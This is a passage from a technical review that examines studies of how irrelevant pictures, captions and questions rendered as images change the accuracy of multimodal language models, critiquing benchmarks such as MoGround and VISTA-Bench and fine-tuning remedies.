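| Qwen2-VL-2B | 49.5 → 44.6 | 59.6 → 54.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 → 67.6 | 86.2 → 80.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.8 → 70.9 | 84.0 → 82.3 | 86.4 |
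| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6 → 75.0 | 87.0 → 85.7 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 45.9 → 45.0 | 54.6 → 52.9 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 73.5 → 73.0 | 89.5 → 89.2 | 89.7 |

On both tests, all 15 models scored lower with the photograph than with random pixels. Many of the individual drops are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all 15 models.

The two tables give different MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a photograph. It scored 63.7% in one, a drop of 5.6 points, and 67.6% in the other, a drop of 1.9 points. Cai and colleagues report that repeated runs varied by less than 0.2 points, so variation between runs can't explain the difference. They may have used different photographs for the two tables. The first table also appears to contain a copying error, since it lists exactly the same scores for InstructBLIP-13B and LLaVA-1.5-13B.

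The researchers conclude that larger models resist interference better, citing the LLaVA-Next family, whose MMLU accuracy with photographs rises with model size. But the larger models score higher with any picture. The drop caused by the photograph shows little trend with size. It was 0.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 0.6 at 34 billion, 0.7 at 72 billion and 0.5 at 110 billion. On OpenBookQA, the 34- and 72-billion-parameter models both lost 2.0 points, slightly more than the smallest one. The evidence that newer models resist photographs better is somewhat stronger. Qwen2-VL-2B lost 4.9 points on MMLU, while the two Qwen3-VL models lost less than 1, although they are also larger. It is unknown whether Qwen3-VL also resists screenshots.

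### The missing text-only condition

Random pixels are an odd baseline because most people who ask a text question attach no picture. They can also lower scores. On OpenBookQA, 12 of the 15 models scored higher with a white canvas than with random pixels. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 4.2 points higher with the white canvas, so the photograph lowered its score by 4.9 points relative to random pixels but 9.1 relative to the white canvas.

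Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 13 open models on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. One condition had no visual tokens, another swapped each picture for one from a different question, and a third replaced the visual tokens with random numbers of the same overall size.

The models scored a median of 5.0 points lower with the wrong picture than with no picture. With random numbers, the median drop was 2.1 points, but it was 5.3 points for models under 3 billion parameters and only 0.4 for larger ones. Random pixels may therefore be a tolerable substitute for no picture when testing a 7-billion-parameter model, although random pixels pass through the image encoder and the random numbers used by Wang and colleagues did not.

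MMBench isolates distraction less well than MMLU because its questions are about pictures, so a wrong picture can also mislead the model.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether usable information about the irrelevant picture reaches the language model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise what kind of thing the picture showed, using only the visual tokens that enter the language model. The classifier was right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The image encoder and connecting network do not filter out an irrelevant picture, so any filtering has to happen inside the language model.

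### Training a model to disregard the picture

Cai and colleagues propose a remedy based on fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. It has three parts.

The researchers first make disturbed copies of training questions. For a text question, the copy keeps the words and the right answer but has a different irrelevant picture, either a photograph or a blank canvas. For a photograph to be classified, the copy adds irrelevant or misleading text. Each training batch mixes the originals and copies with ordinary questions about pictures, so that the model keeps learning to use pictures where they matter. The model learns to give the right answer to both versions.

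The next part adds worst-case noise. A photograph is only one possible distraction, and a model might learn to disregard photographs without learning to disregard anything else. The researchers therefore search for the small disturbance that does most damage, using a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Add small random numbers to the vectors of the irrelevant tokens. In a text question these are the visual tokens. A mask of zeros and ones keeps the noise away from the words of the question.
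2. Calculate how the model's error would change if each of those numbers were slightly larger.
3. Move the numbers in the direction that increases the error, then cut back any that exceed a fixed limit. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the limit was 0.001.
4. Repeat. LLaVA-1.5-7B did best with two rounds.
5. Train the model to give the right answer in spite of the noise.

The third part penalizes inconsistency. The model gives each possible answer a probability *p* on the clean question and *q* on the disturbed one, and the penalty is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers also tried a symmetrical variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with similar results. Suppose the clean probabilities are 70% for A and 10% each for B, C and D, and a photograph shifts them to 40% each for A and C and 10% each for B and D. The penalty is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4)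 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25. It would be zero if the photograph had changed nothing.

The total that training tries to minimise is

*L*(total) = *L*(answers) + *L*(noise) + λ*L*(consistency),

where the first two terms measure errors on the originals and copies and on the noisy versions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, λ was 0.01. In the example, the penalty would add only 0.0025, while the error term for the disturbed question, assuming that A is correct, is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The penalty is therefore a gentle nudge compared with the training on right answers.

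How much each part of the method helps depends on the distraction. Training on disturbed copies alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMLU accuracy with a photograph attached from 45.2% to 50.7%, and the full method raised it to 50.9%. The disturbed copies contained photographs, but no screenshots appeared in training. After training on disturbed copies alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.7 points on MMLU when screenshots were attached, falling from 70.4% to 63.7%. Adding the worst-case noise to training reduced that loss to 0.7 points.

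Training also worked better with the mask, which limits the noise to some of the tokens. When the researchers added noise to all the tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.7% on OpenBookQA with screenshots, versus over 81% with the mask. Its overall accuracy on three tests about pictures was 63.8% before training, and it fell to 61.5% without the mask but rose to 66.8% with it.

With the remedy, LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on questions that need pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy on the same three tests rose from 80.3% to 80.9%. If the models had learned to ignore irrelevant pictures by paying less attention to all pictures, they would have done worse on these questions.

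### Robustness or ordinary learning

The full training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA with a photograph from 56.4% to 81.0%. Only about 5 points of that roughly 25-point gain came from robustness to the photograph. The training included 4,957 OpenBookQA questions, and accuracy with random pixels also rose, from 62.4% to 81.8%. Accuracy was 6.0 points lower with the photograph than with random pixels before training, and 0.8 points lower afterwards.

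The results are clearer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMLU, where accuracy barely changed with random pixels, from 69.3% to 69.8%, but rose from 57.0% to 69.7% with screenshots. Nearly all of that gain is robustness to a kind of picture that was not in the model's training data.

However, the questions were still similar to those used in training. Cai and colleagues list separate training and test sets, but they give the size of MMLU's training set as 7 million, far more than the number of questions in MMLU. They also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, which is fairer evidence because it played no part in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the full training.

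| Model | Random pixels | Photograph | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.6 → 84.1 | 83.7 → 82.7 | 79.6 → 82.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.4 → 62.8 | 51.6 → 62.0 | 51.8 → 62.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.7 → 57.6 | 35.8 → 56.4 | 36.5 → 57.0 |

Only Qwen had a large drop to repair. Screenshots cost it 6.0 points before training and 1.5 afterwards, so the robustness did carry over to new questions. But its accuracy with random pixels also fell by 1.5 points, and with a photograph it did slightly worse than before. If we ignore photographs, the training pays off for Qwen only when more than a third of its questions come with a screenshot, because it gains 3.0 points on those and loses 1.5 on the rest. (ARC-Challenge's test set has about 1,200 questions, so differences of a point or so could be chance.)

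LLaVA-1.5-7B became less sensitive to photographs and screenshots, but its drops were below 2 points to begin with. Its gain of over 9 points with random pixels is ordinary learning, as expected, since OpenBookQA also consists of four-option school science questions. InstructBLIP-7B originally scored higher with a photograph or screenshot than with random pixels, so there was no interference to remove, and its large gains cannot be evidence of robustness. It may mainly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

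### Asking the model to think first

Fine-tuning requires access to the model and several hours on expensive hardware, so a prompt that had the same effect would be more convenient. Cai and colleagues tried prompting the model to think step by step. They asked it to identify what information the picture provides, what the question is asking and whether any parts are misleading, and then to give its final answer.

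The prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MMLU accuracy from 69.3% to 61.5% with random pixels and from 63.7% to 57.4% with a photograph. On OpenBookQA, the photograph lowered the model's accuracy by 9.0 points with the prompt and 8.4 without it. The photograph no longer reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA when the prompt was used, but only because the prompt had cut it to about 39% with either picture.

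Cai and colleagues infer that the problem lies in how the model combines pictures and text internally, and that reasoning alone cannot resolve it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. The prompt directs the model to the picture before mentioning the question, which is the wrong order for a text question. It also ends with an instruction to write only the final answer on a separate line, which a model could easily take to mean that it should leave out the reasoning.

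They also tested R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training in reasoning. Its OpenBookQA score fell 3.6 points, from 81.2% with random pixels to 77.6% with a photograph. The original model was more sensitive to the photograph, falling 8.4 points to 77.5%, so the two models were about equally accurate with it. False descriptions of a photograph affected the reasoning model much more, lowering its score on an image classification test by 11.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the original. Many of its written explanations used irrelevant material as evidence for long, invented interpretations. Both models are now old, and later experiments have tested distractors on stronger reasoning models.

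### Pictures from earlier in the conversation

An irrelevant picture can come from earlier in the conversation. If someone asks a chatbot about three holiday photographs and then gives it a mathematics problem, the photographs are still part of the input. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Task Interference* with one, three or five earlier exchanges, each with the correct reply already filled in. They drew the exchanges and the final question from six datasets, including VQAv2 and the mathematics questions of MMLU.

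With three earlier exchanges, a history of VQAv2 picture questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini's MMLU score by 4.8%. A history of MMLU questions lowered its VQAv2 score by 62.6%. These are relative changes, not percentage points, and the comparison is with a history from the same dataset as the final question. The formula is

100 × (*E*(switched) − *E*(same)) / *E*(same),

where *E* is the score. If GPT-4.1-mini solved 60% of the mathematics problems after three other mathematics problems, a 4.8% fall would leave it at 57.1% after three picture questions.

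Comparing with a history from the same dataset keeps the number of earlier exchanges constant, but it makes harm from the pictures hard to detect. Three solved mathematics problems are useful examples, and a model that sees three picture questions instead loses that help. That loss may explain the entire 4.8% drop. A history of film reviews, which contains no pictures, lowered the MMLU score by 15.7%, so the pictures can hardly have been the main problem.

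The loss of examples matters even more for VQAv2, where the expected answers are very short. GPT-4.1-mini's answers averaged 1.69 words after earlier VQAv2 questions and 3.69 after MMLU questions. In one case the model answered "yes" after picture questions and "Yes, the leaves are large" after MMLU questions. The scoring compares the reply with answers that people gave, so the longer reply fails even though it means the same thing. Some of the 62.6% fall therefore comes from a change of style. Other errors were more substantial, such as "playing catch" in place of "soccer" on a similar dataset, but Kawarada and colleagues do not work out how much of the fall each kind of error explains.

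The same asymmetry appeared in all four models they tested. The table shows the average relative change with three earlier exchanges.

| Model | Text history, picture question | Picture history, text question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −30.4% | −2.9% |
| Gemma-3n | −39.9% | −5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | −29.4% | +0.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | −16.1% | −1.0% |

Kawarada and colleagues suggest that after a long run of text, a model keeps relying on text alone and neglects a later picture. The change in answer length is a simpler explanation for part of the fall. A multiple-choice version of the picture questions would help to separate these explanations, because a long answer that names the right letter would still count as correct. A condition with no history would show whether the earlier pictures themselves harm performance on the text questions.

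## Questions whose answer lies in only one of picture or text

Unlike MMLU questions, many questions come with both a picture and a text about the same subject, and either could contain the answer. Suppose a model sees a still life and correctly answers that there are two eggs in the painted nest, but changes its answer to three when a caption is added. The change may be a reasonable use of evidence if the caption mentions three eggs, but if it mentions only the nest, the model had no reason to abandon its correct answer. A tester needs to check what each input contains to tell these cases apart.

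In *Defying Distractions in Multimodal Tasks*, Yang, Jiang and Zhao (2026) introduced IR-VQA, a benchmark that includes questions answerable from only the picture or only the text. One part adds irrelevant pictures to questions that need none, another adds irrelevant text to questions about a picture, and a third uses text only. *Irrelevance Robust Visual Question Answering (IR-VQA)*, the summary released with the data, reports that even GPT-4o lost significant accuracy. Fine-tuning on the data improved results on both IR-VQA and established tests.

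*MoGround*, a benchmark released in September 2026, checks whether the answer to each question lies in the picture or the text. It objects that IR-VQA has no such check, so distraction may not be the only cause of the accuracy drops. The objection is strongest where IR-VQA adds text to a picture question, because a passage on a related subject can easily contain information relevant to the answer. It is weaker for questions that need no picture, since few photographs could support one option in a grammar question, for example.

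### Checking each question three ways

MoGround starts from real pictures with captions: everyday photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. For each picture, a language model writes two questions, each with four options. The picture question asks about something visible in the picture but missing from the caption, such as the number of eggs in a nest. For the text question, the model first adds a fact to the caption, such as the city where a park is, and then asks about that fact. Neither question may contain words like "image" or "caption", which would reveal where the answer is.

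A model then answers every question three times: with the picture alone, with the caption alone and with both. A picture question stays in the benchmark only if the model is right with the picture alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. The same test applies to text questions, with picture and caption swapped. Of 14,373 candidates, 74.5% failed. The failure rate ranged from 46.9% for questions about medical scans to 85.9% for questions about charts. Removing duplicates left 3,418 questions.

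The rejection rate overstates how often the wrong input contained the answer. The checking model always has to choose an option, so even when the answer is only in the picture, it should guess correctly from the caption about a quarter of the time, and the question is then rejected.

The check is also less independent than *MoGround* suggests. The paper's appendix shows that the same model wrote and checked the questions for each source of pictures, although the paper describes the checker as a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both for the photographs and charts, and Gemini 3 Flash did both for the paintings and scans. Each model re-answered only 120 of the other's questions. The reported agreement of 94% shows that the second model could usually answer from the right input, but not that it failed with the wrong one.

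Two of the researchers independently audited the same 250 questions and judged that the answer lay in only the intended input for 97.6% and 96.8% of them. They found 2 and 4 questions, respectively, that the other input also answered, and 10 and 9 whose marked answer was wrong, which matters when the effects are only a few per cent. Recalculating the results on the 112 picture questions that passed the audit changed the models' flip rates by at most 1.7 points, some up and some down. The seven models in the main experiment also did no better than chance on picture questions when they had only the caption.

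### Captions added to picture questions

The researchers tested seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives percentages for the picture questions. The filler is neutral text as long as the caption.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Flip rate, caption | Flip rate, filler | Accuracy drop with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
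| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has the highest flip rate of the seven models but the smallest accuracy drop, so accuracy alone would make it look the most robust. The captions turned 128 of its right answers wrong, but they also turned 107 wrong answers right.

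Filler caused nearly half as many flips as real captions, so a good part of the flip rate comes from answers that almost any extra text would have changed. Subtracting the filler rate leaves 1.2 points for InternVL3-8B and 6.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. So the weaker models are more sensitive to what a caption says, not just to its length.

Charts and medical scans produced more flips than photographs, with averages of 11.3%, 10.5% and 6.8%. LLaVA-NeXT-8B flipped on 24.5% of the charts.

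When the answer was in the text, an irrelevant picture changed at most 0.5% of any model's answers. The questions were too easy for this to show much about the effect of pictures. For example, one caption begins "According to UNICEF data", and the question is which organisation provided the data. Every model answered about 99% or more of the text questions correctly, usually with so much confidence that no picture could have changed the answer.

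A separate set of 125 handwritten questions has more tempting captions. One question asks what is at the top of a painting of St Petersburg. The right answer is some fading grey, but the caption mentions the city's sunshine, eagles and pigeons, which are the three wrong options. Such captions flipped an average of 27.4% of the seven models' answers to the picture questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had lower flip rates of 9.1% and 11.7%, but these amount to just 5 and 7 flips, since only 63 of the handwritten questions are picture questions. The captions are also closer to misleading cues than to irrelevant text, because each one names wrong answers.

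### Harder questions in both directions

To compare captions and pictures fairly, the researchers built a harder set of questions from two existing tests. It has 2,261 questions about photographs from A-OKVQA, which also require general knowledge, and 2,496 reading-comprehension questions from RACE-high, a collection of school English exams. They paired each photograph question with the caption of a different photograph on a similar subject, and each reading passage with a photograph on a similar subject.

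| Model | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, reading | Flip rate from captions | Flip rate from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 96 | 96 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99 | 85 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 91 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90 | 90 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 96 | 82 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 86 | 74 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85 | 66 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

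Pictures now caused a higher flip rate than captions in five of the seven models, although for InternVL3-8B the difference could be due to chance. *MoGround* concludes that a model is more easily distracted from the kind of input it handles less well. For each model, the researchers calculated how much higher its accuracy was on reading than on photographs, and how much higher its flip rate was with captions than with pictures. The correlation between these two differences is 0.86.

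Seven models are too few to establish much more than the direction of that relationship. The correlation's 95% confidence interval is about 0.30 to 0.98, and this assumes that the models are independent, although five of the seven contain a language model from the Qwen family. The models also fall into two groups. Three are about equally accurate on both tests, and four are 12 to 19 points worse at reading. Within the second group, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B come in the reverse of the predicted order. The correlation stays above 0.79 when any one model is left out, but this is only weak support because the pattern depends on the contrast between the two groups.

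There is also only one test for each kind of input. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 99% on the photographs, so its training data may have included these questions or very similar ones, which would make its answers unusually hard to disrupt. Its apparent advantage with pictures over text may then reflect only training on A-OKVQA. The harder set also did not go through the three-way check. Instead, a language model screened its added captions and removed the 9.6% that supported or contradicted an option, and the human auditors found only one remaining caption that gave away an answer.

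The researchers have more data for a simpler claim, that flips become rarer as accuracy rises. They fitted one line to 70 results, each for one model, one subject area and one kind of input:

flip rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy,

with both in per cent. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly should flip on about 3.6% of its right answers, and one at 60% on about 11.4%. The correlation is −0.90, or −0.82 for picture questions alone. Differences between the models, such as their training data, could have produced this pattern. To rule that out, the researchers took each model separately and shrank the pictures in steps, which lowered its accuracy. Its flip rate rose along much the same line.

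*MoGround* argues that this result is not built into the measure, because the flip rate includes only questions the model first answered correctly. But those correct answers include lucky guesses, which weakens the argument. If the models guess whenever they don't know, luck accounts for about 39% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct answers on the base set and about 5% of InternVL3-8B's. Less accurate models would then flip more even if captions never changed an answer that a model knew.

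A more direct measure of how strongly a model favors an answer is its margin before the caption is added, which is the score of the right option minus the highest score of a wrong one. When a question whose answer later flipped was paired with one whose answer did not, the flipped question had the smaller margin about 87% of the time in the base set and 92% in the harder set. Many flips therefore seem to happen because the model was already close to choosing another answer.

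### Irrelevant text and answers that are nearly tied

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, describe how margins change. They added unrelated Wikipedia passages to yes-or-no questions about pictures and tested four open models. Here the margin *m* is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage was close to a simple function of the margin without it:

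*m*(with passage) ≈ *a* × *m*(without) + *b*.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is present, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The passage roughly halves the model's confidence and pushes every answer towards "no". A margin of 1.5, which is odds of 4.5 to 1 for "yes", becomes 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225, so the answer changes to "no". A "yes" should change only if its margin was below 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9.

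The way a passage was introduced had a large effect on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On MME, a broad test, adding a passage changed 4.3% of the model's answers. Adding the same passage with a sentence introducing it as a caption "possibly related to the image" changed 42.0%, nearly all from "yes" to "no". Checking the evidence matters here too, because a model that takes the passage for a real caption has some reason to doubt that the picture shows an object the caption never mentions.

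Other studies have concluded that text distracts models more than pictures do. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* that added text generally reduced accuracy more than visual distractions did. Deng and colleagues gave ten models false descriptions of pictures and warned them that the text might be wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 79.5% to 28.7%, whereas Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.2%. But false descriptions test which source a model follows when the two conflict, rather than whether it can ignore irrelevant material.

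MoGround's two sets show that the answer to this dispute depends heavily on the questions. On the base set, text seems to distract the seven models far more than pictures do, but on the harder set, pictures distract most of the same models more. Comparing the two effects means little unless the picture questions and text questions are about equally hard for the model and the added captions and pictures are about equally tempting, and no study has matched both.

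### The conflict with the MMLU results

MoGround's results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are hard to reconcile with those of Cai and colleagues, who found that app screenshots lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU by 12.3 points. On MoGround's reading questions, pictures changed only 15 of the model's 2,274 right answers to wrong ones, or 0.7%.

The choice of measure can't explain this gap, because the gap is even wider when measured by flip rate. The flip rate with screenshots was at least 17.7%, about 25 times the rate on the reading questions.

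Harder questions explain some of this harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69% on MMLU and 91% on the reading questions, and MoGround's fitted line predicts a flip rate of about 9% for a model at 69%. That could account for the harm from photographs on MMLU, which was at least 8.1% in one of Cai and colleagues' tables and at least 2.7% in the other, but for only half the harm from screenshots. Their elementary science questions are a better test of whether difficulty explains the harm, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86% on them, close to its reading score. Photographs still flipped at least 9.8% of its right answers in the main comparison, and screenshots at least 19.3%.

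The kind of picture may explain some of the rest. All of MoGround's added pictures on the reading questions came from a collection of captioned web images, which are mostly photographs rather than screenshots full of words. On the science questions, screenshots lowered accuracy about twice as much as photographs did, so the difference between them could account for roughly half the lost accuracy. The other half, which occurs even with photographs, needs another explanation.

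One possible explanation is that a reading passage contains the evidence for the answer, while a science question requires the model to recall a fact. A model can answer both kinds of question equally accurately but with very different margins, and an answer that relies on recall may be easier to change than one stated a few lines earlier. Cai and colleagues report only accuracy, but the margins on their questions would test this idea.

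The length of the text may matter too. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain their formula by how attention divides its weight between the original input and the added material. If every token got the same weight, a 100-token question with a 256-token picture would keep 28% of the total, while a 500-token passage and question with the same picture would keep 66%. Real models don't weight tokens equally, and the blank canvases in Cai and colleagues' experiments did almost no harm despite adding visual tokens. But a long passage could still weaken the effect of a picture with distracting content.

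How answers were extracted seems a less likely cause. MoGround takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability, so every question gets a usable answer. Cai and colleagues also define a model's answer as its most probable option. If they instead calculated accuracy from written replies, a reply that described the screenshot without naming an option would have counted as wrong, and some of the 12.3 points would come from such replies.

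A study would settle most of this uncertainty if it attached the same photographs and screenshots to both the reading and the science questions and scored them all the same way.

### Reducing flips by changing the weights

MoGround's remedy is a small correction to the weights of a finished model. The researchers train it on 2,050 of the benchmark's questions with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* as they are and learns a compact set of changes Δ to the attention layers. The corrected model uses

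*W* + *w*Δ,

where *w* sets the strength of the correction. They settled on *w* = 0.5. Above about 0.75 the flip rate began to rise again, and accuracy on other tests kept falling.

In training, half of the picture questions appear without their caption, a quarter with the true caption, and a quarter with a false caption that points to the most tempting wrong option. This teaches the model to rely on the picture for those questions. Text questions keep both inputs and count double, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original answers to them. These measures are meant to keep the model from learning to ignore text.

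The correction reduced flips from captions by an average of 51% on the base test questions, 47% on the handwritten ones and 29% on the harder set, which was not used in training. Average accuracy on four other picture tests fell by only 0.1 points. Telling the models that the caption might be irrelevant did not help. The average flip rate on the base questions rose from 7.6% to 8.3%, compared with 3.7% for the correction.

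Some of the improvement in accuracy is ordinary learning. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 7.2 points higher on the base test questions with both inputs present, but fewer flips can account for little more than 1 of those points. Most of the gain must come from questions that the model previously could not answer from the picture.

The correction also made pictures more distracting. On the harder set, LLaVA-NeXT-8B's flip rate fell by about 0.9 points for captions (from 2.4%) but rose by 2.4 points for pictures (from 3.0%), so the model lost more right answers overall than before. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost slightly fewer, as its flip rate fell by about 0.6 points for captions and rose by 0.3 points for pictures.

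## The same MMLU question typed or shown as an image

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy seven models lose when a question is shown as an image instead of typed, which Lim and Lee's all-image design can't measure. On MMLU, five models lost at most about 7 points, and a sixth did better with the image. The seventh lost 26 points, but it more than recovered them when the researchers typed the instruction and left only the question in the image.

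### Five ways of giving the same content

Sun and colleagues used seven tests. MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) consist entirely of text, so the researchers had to make the images themselves. The other two, QASPER and SQuAD, ask about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, which already exist as pages people look at. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and the researchers advise against reading much into its results.

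Each model received the content in five ways:

- Text mode: the question and the instruction are both typed.
- Image mode: the question and the instruction are both in a picture, as black text on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels, and nothing is typed.
- Typed instruction: the question is in the picture, but the instruction is typed.
- One-pass transcription: the typed instruction tells the model to write out all the text in the picture and then solve the problem, in a single reply.
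- Two-pass transcription: the model only writes out the text. The researchers then give it this transcript as a new typed question, without the picture.

The transcription conditions test whether misreading explains a loss of accuracy. If a model does badly with a picture but well with its own transcript of that picture, it can read the words, and the loss must have another cause.

### Results on MMLU

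The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Text mode | Image mode | Typed instruction | One-pass transcription | Two-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.8 | 33.9 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 71.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 80.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 37.9 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 0.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 34.4 | 67.1 |
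| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.3 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 34.5 | 73.6 |

Sun and colleagues say models score 1 to 8 points lower on MMLU and GPQA when the questions are shown as images instead of typed. Only four of the seven MMLU results fit that range. Of the other three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 0.4 points, InternVL3-8B lost 25.9 and Pixtral-12B gained 4.9.

InternVL3-8B could evidently read the questions, because it scored 69.1% when they were in the picture and only the instruction was typed. Its 33.9% in image mode is therefore a poor measure of how well it reads text in images. It may have overlooked the instruction in the picture and replied in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Something similar must have happened with one-pass transcription, where InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored below 1%. Guessing would have given them about 25%, so hardly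 any of their replies can have contained a usable answer.

The text-mode scores may themselves be too low. InternVL3.5-8B scored 64.0% on the original typed questions and 80.8% on its own transcripts of them, although a transcript can't contain more information than the original. The prompt is a likely cause. In the MMLU example that Sun and colleagues print, the typed version begins with an instruction to respond with just the letter, which the picture leaves out. If all the questions followed this pattern, text mode discouraged the models from reasoning before they answered, and the reported drops understate how much pictures reduce accuracy.

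*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different losses for some of the same models. It gives 1,500 questions from existing tests both as typed text and as pictures, including 500 that test knowledge and need no other image. In a preliminary experiment on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 76.0% on text to 68.5% on pictures, almost exactly the drop that Sun and colleagues found. But the drops on the finished benchmark's 500 knowledge questions agree poorly with Sun and colleagues' results. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain.

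| Model | MMLU (Sun and colleagues) | 500 knowledge questions (VISTA-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4 | −0.4 |

With 500 questions, chance can't explain the difference between a drop of 1.4 points and one of 13. VISTA-Bench's variety of fonts may contribute, as may its formulas and code, which the researchers typeset with LaTeX. The two teams may also have allowed GPT-5.2 different amounts of reasoning. Whatever the cause, the size of GPT-5.2's drop depends on how it is tested.

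Larger models don't always lose less accuracy when the question is shown as an image. The largest InternVL3.5 model, with 241 billion parameters, lost 16.8 points on the knowledge questions, more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B each lost only 0.6 points. PixelWorld, a 2025 benchmark by Lyu, Ma and Chen, had already found that the loss depends on the task.

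### Arithmetic problems and long documents

The losses on GSM8K were far more uneven than on MMLU.

| Model | Text mode | Image mode | Typed instruction | Two-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
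| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |

Sun and colleagues write that several models lost more than 60 points, but only Qwen3-VL-8B lost that much in image mode, where the instruction is in the picture along with the question. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 90.6 points on GSM8K when the instruction was typed, but almost nothing in image mode. Typing the instruction greatly helped InternVL3-8B on MMLU, however, so neither arrangement is a neutral way to present a question.

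With two-pass transcription, in which a model transcribes the problem and then solves it from the transcript, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B matched or exceeded their text-mode accuracy. They could therefore read the problems, even though they solved fewer of them directly from the picture. The same method lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 96.5% directly from the picture to 68.2% from its own transcripts.

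On QASPER, images seemed to help. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly from the typed papers and 77.3% from images of the PDF pages, and the other four models also improved. Sun and colleagues credit the models' training on real documents, and note that artificial images of the text gave lower scores than the real pages. But GPT-5.2 scored between 70% and 71% with artificial images, so most of its gain didn't depend on real pages. Something about the long typed papers must have lowered the model's score on them.

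It is also unclear which questions these scores cover. According to the main text, the researchers removed questions that depend on tables or figures, but the appendix labels the same scores as coming from those questions. If the appendix is right, the PDF pages contained information that the typed papers lacked.

(GPT-5.2's fall on SQuAD, from 97.5% to 71.7%, is probably a copying error. The appendix lists the same 71.69 under a different measure, and whole and half marks on 100 questions can't add up to it.)

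### Shorter reasoning from pictures

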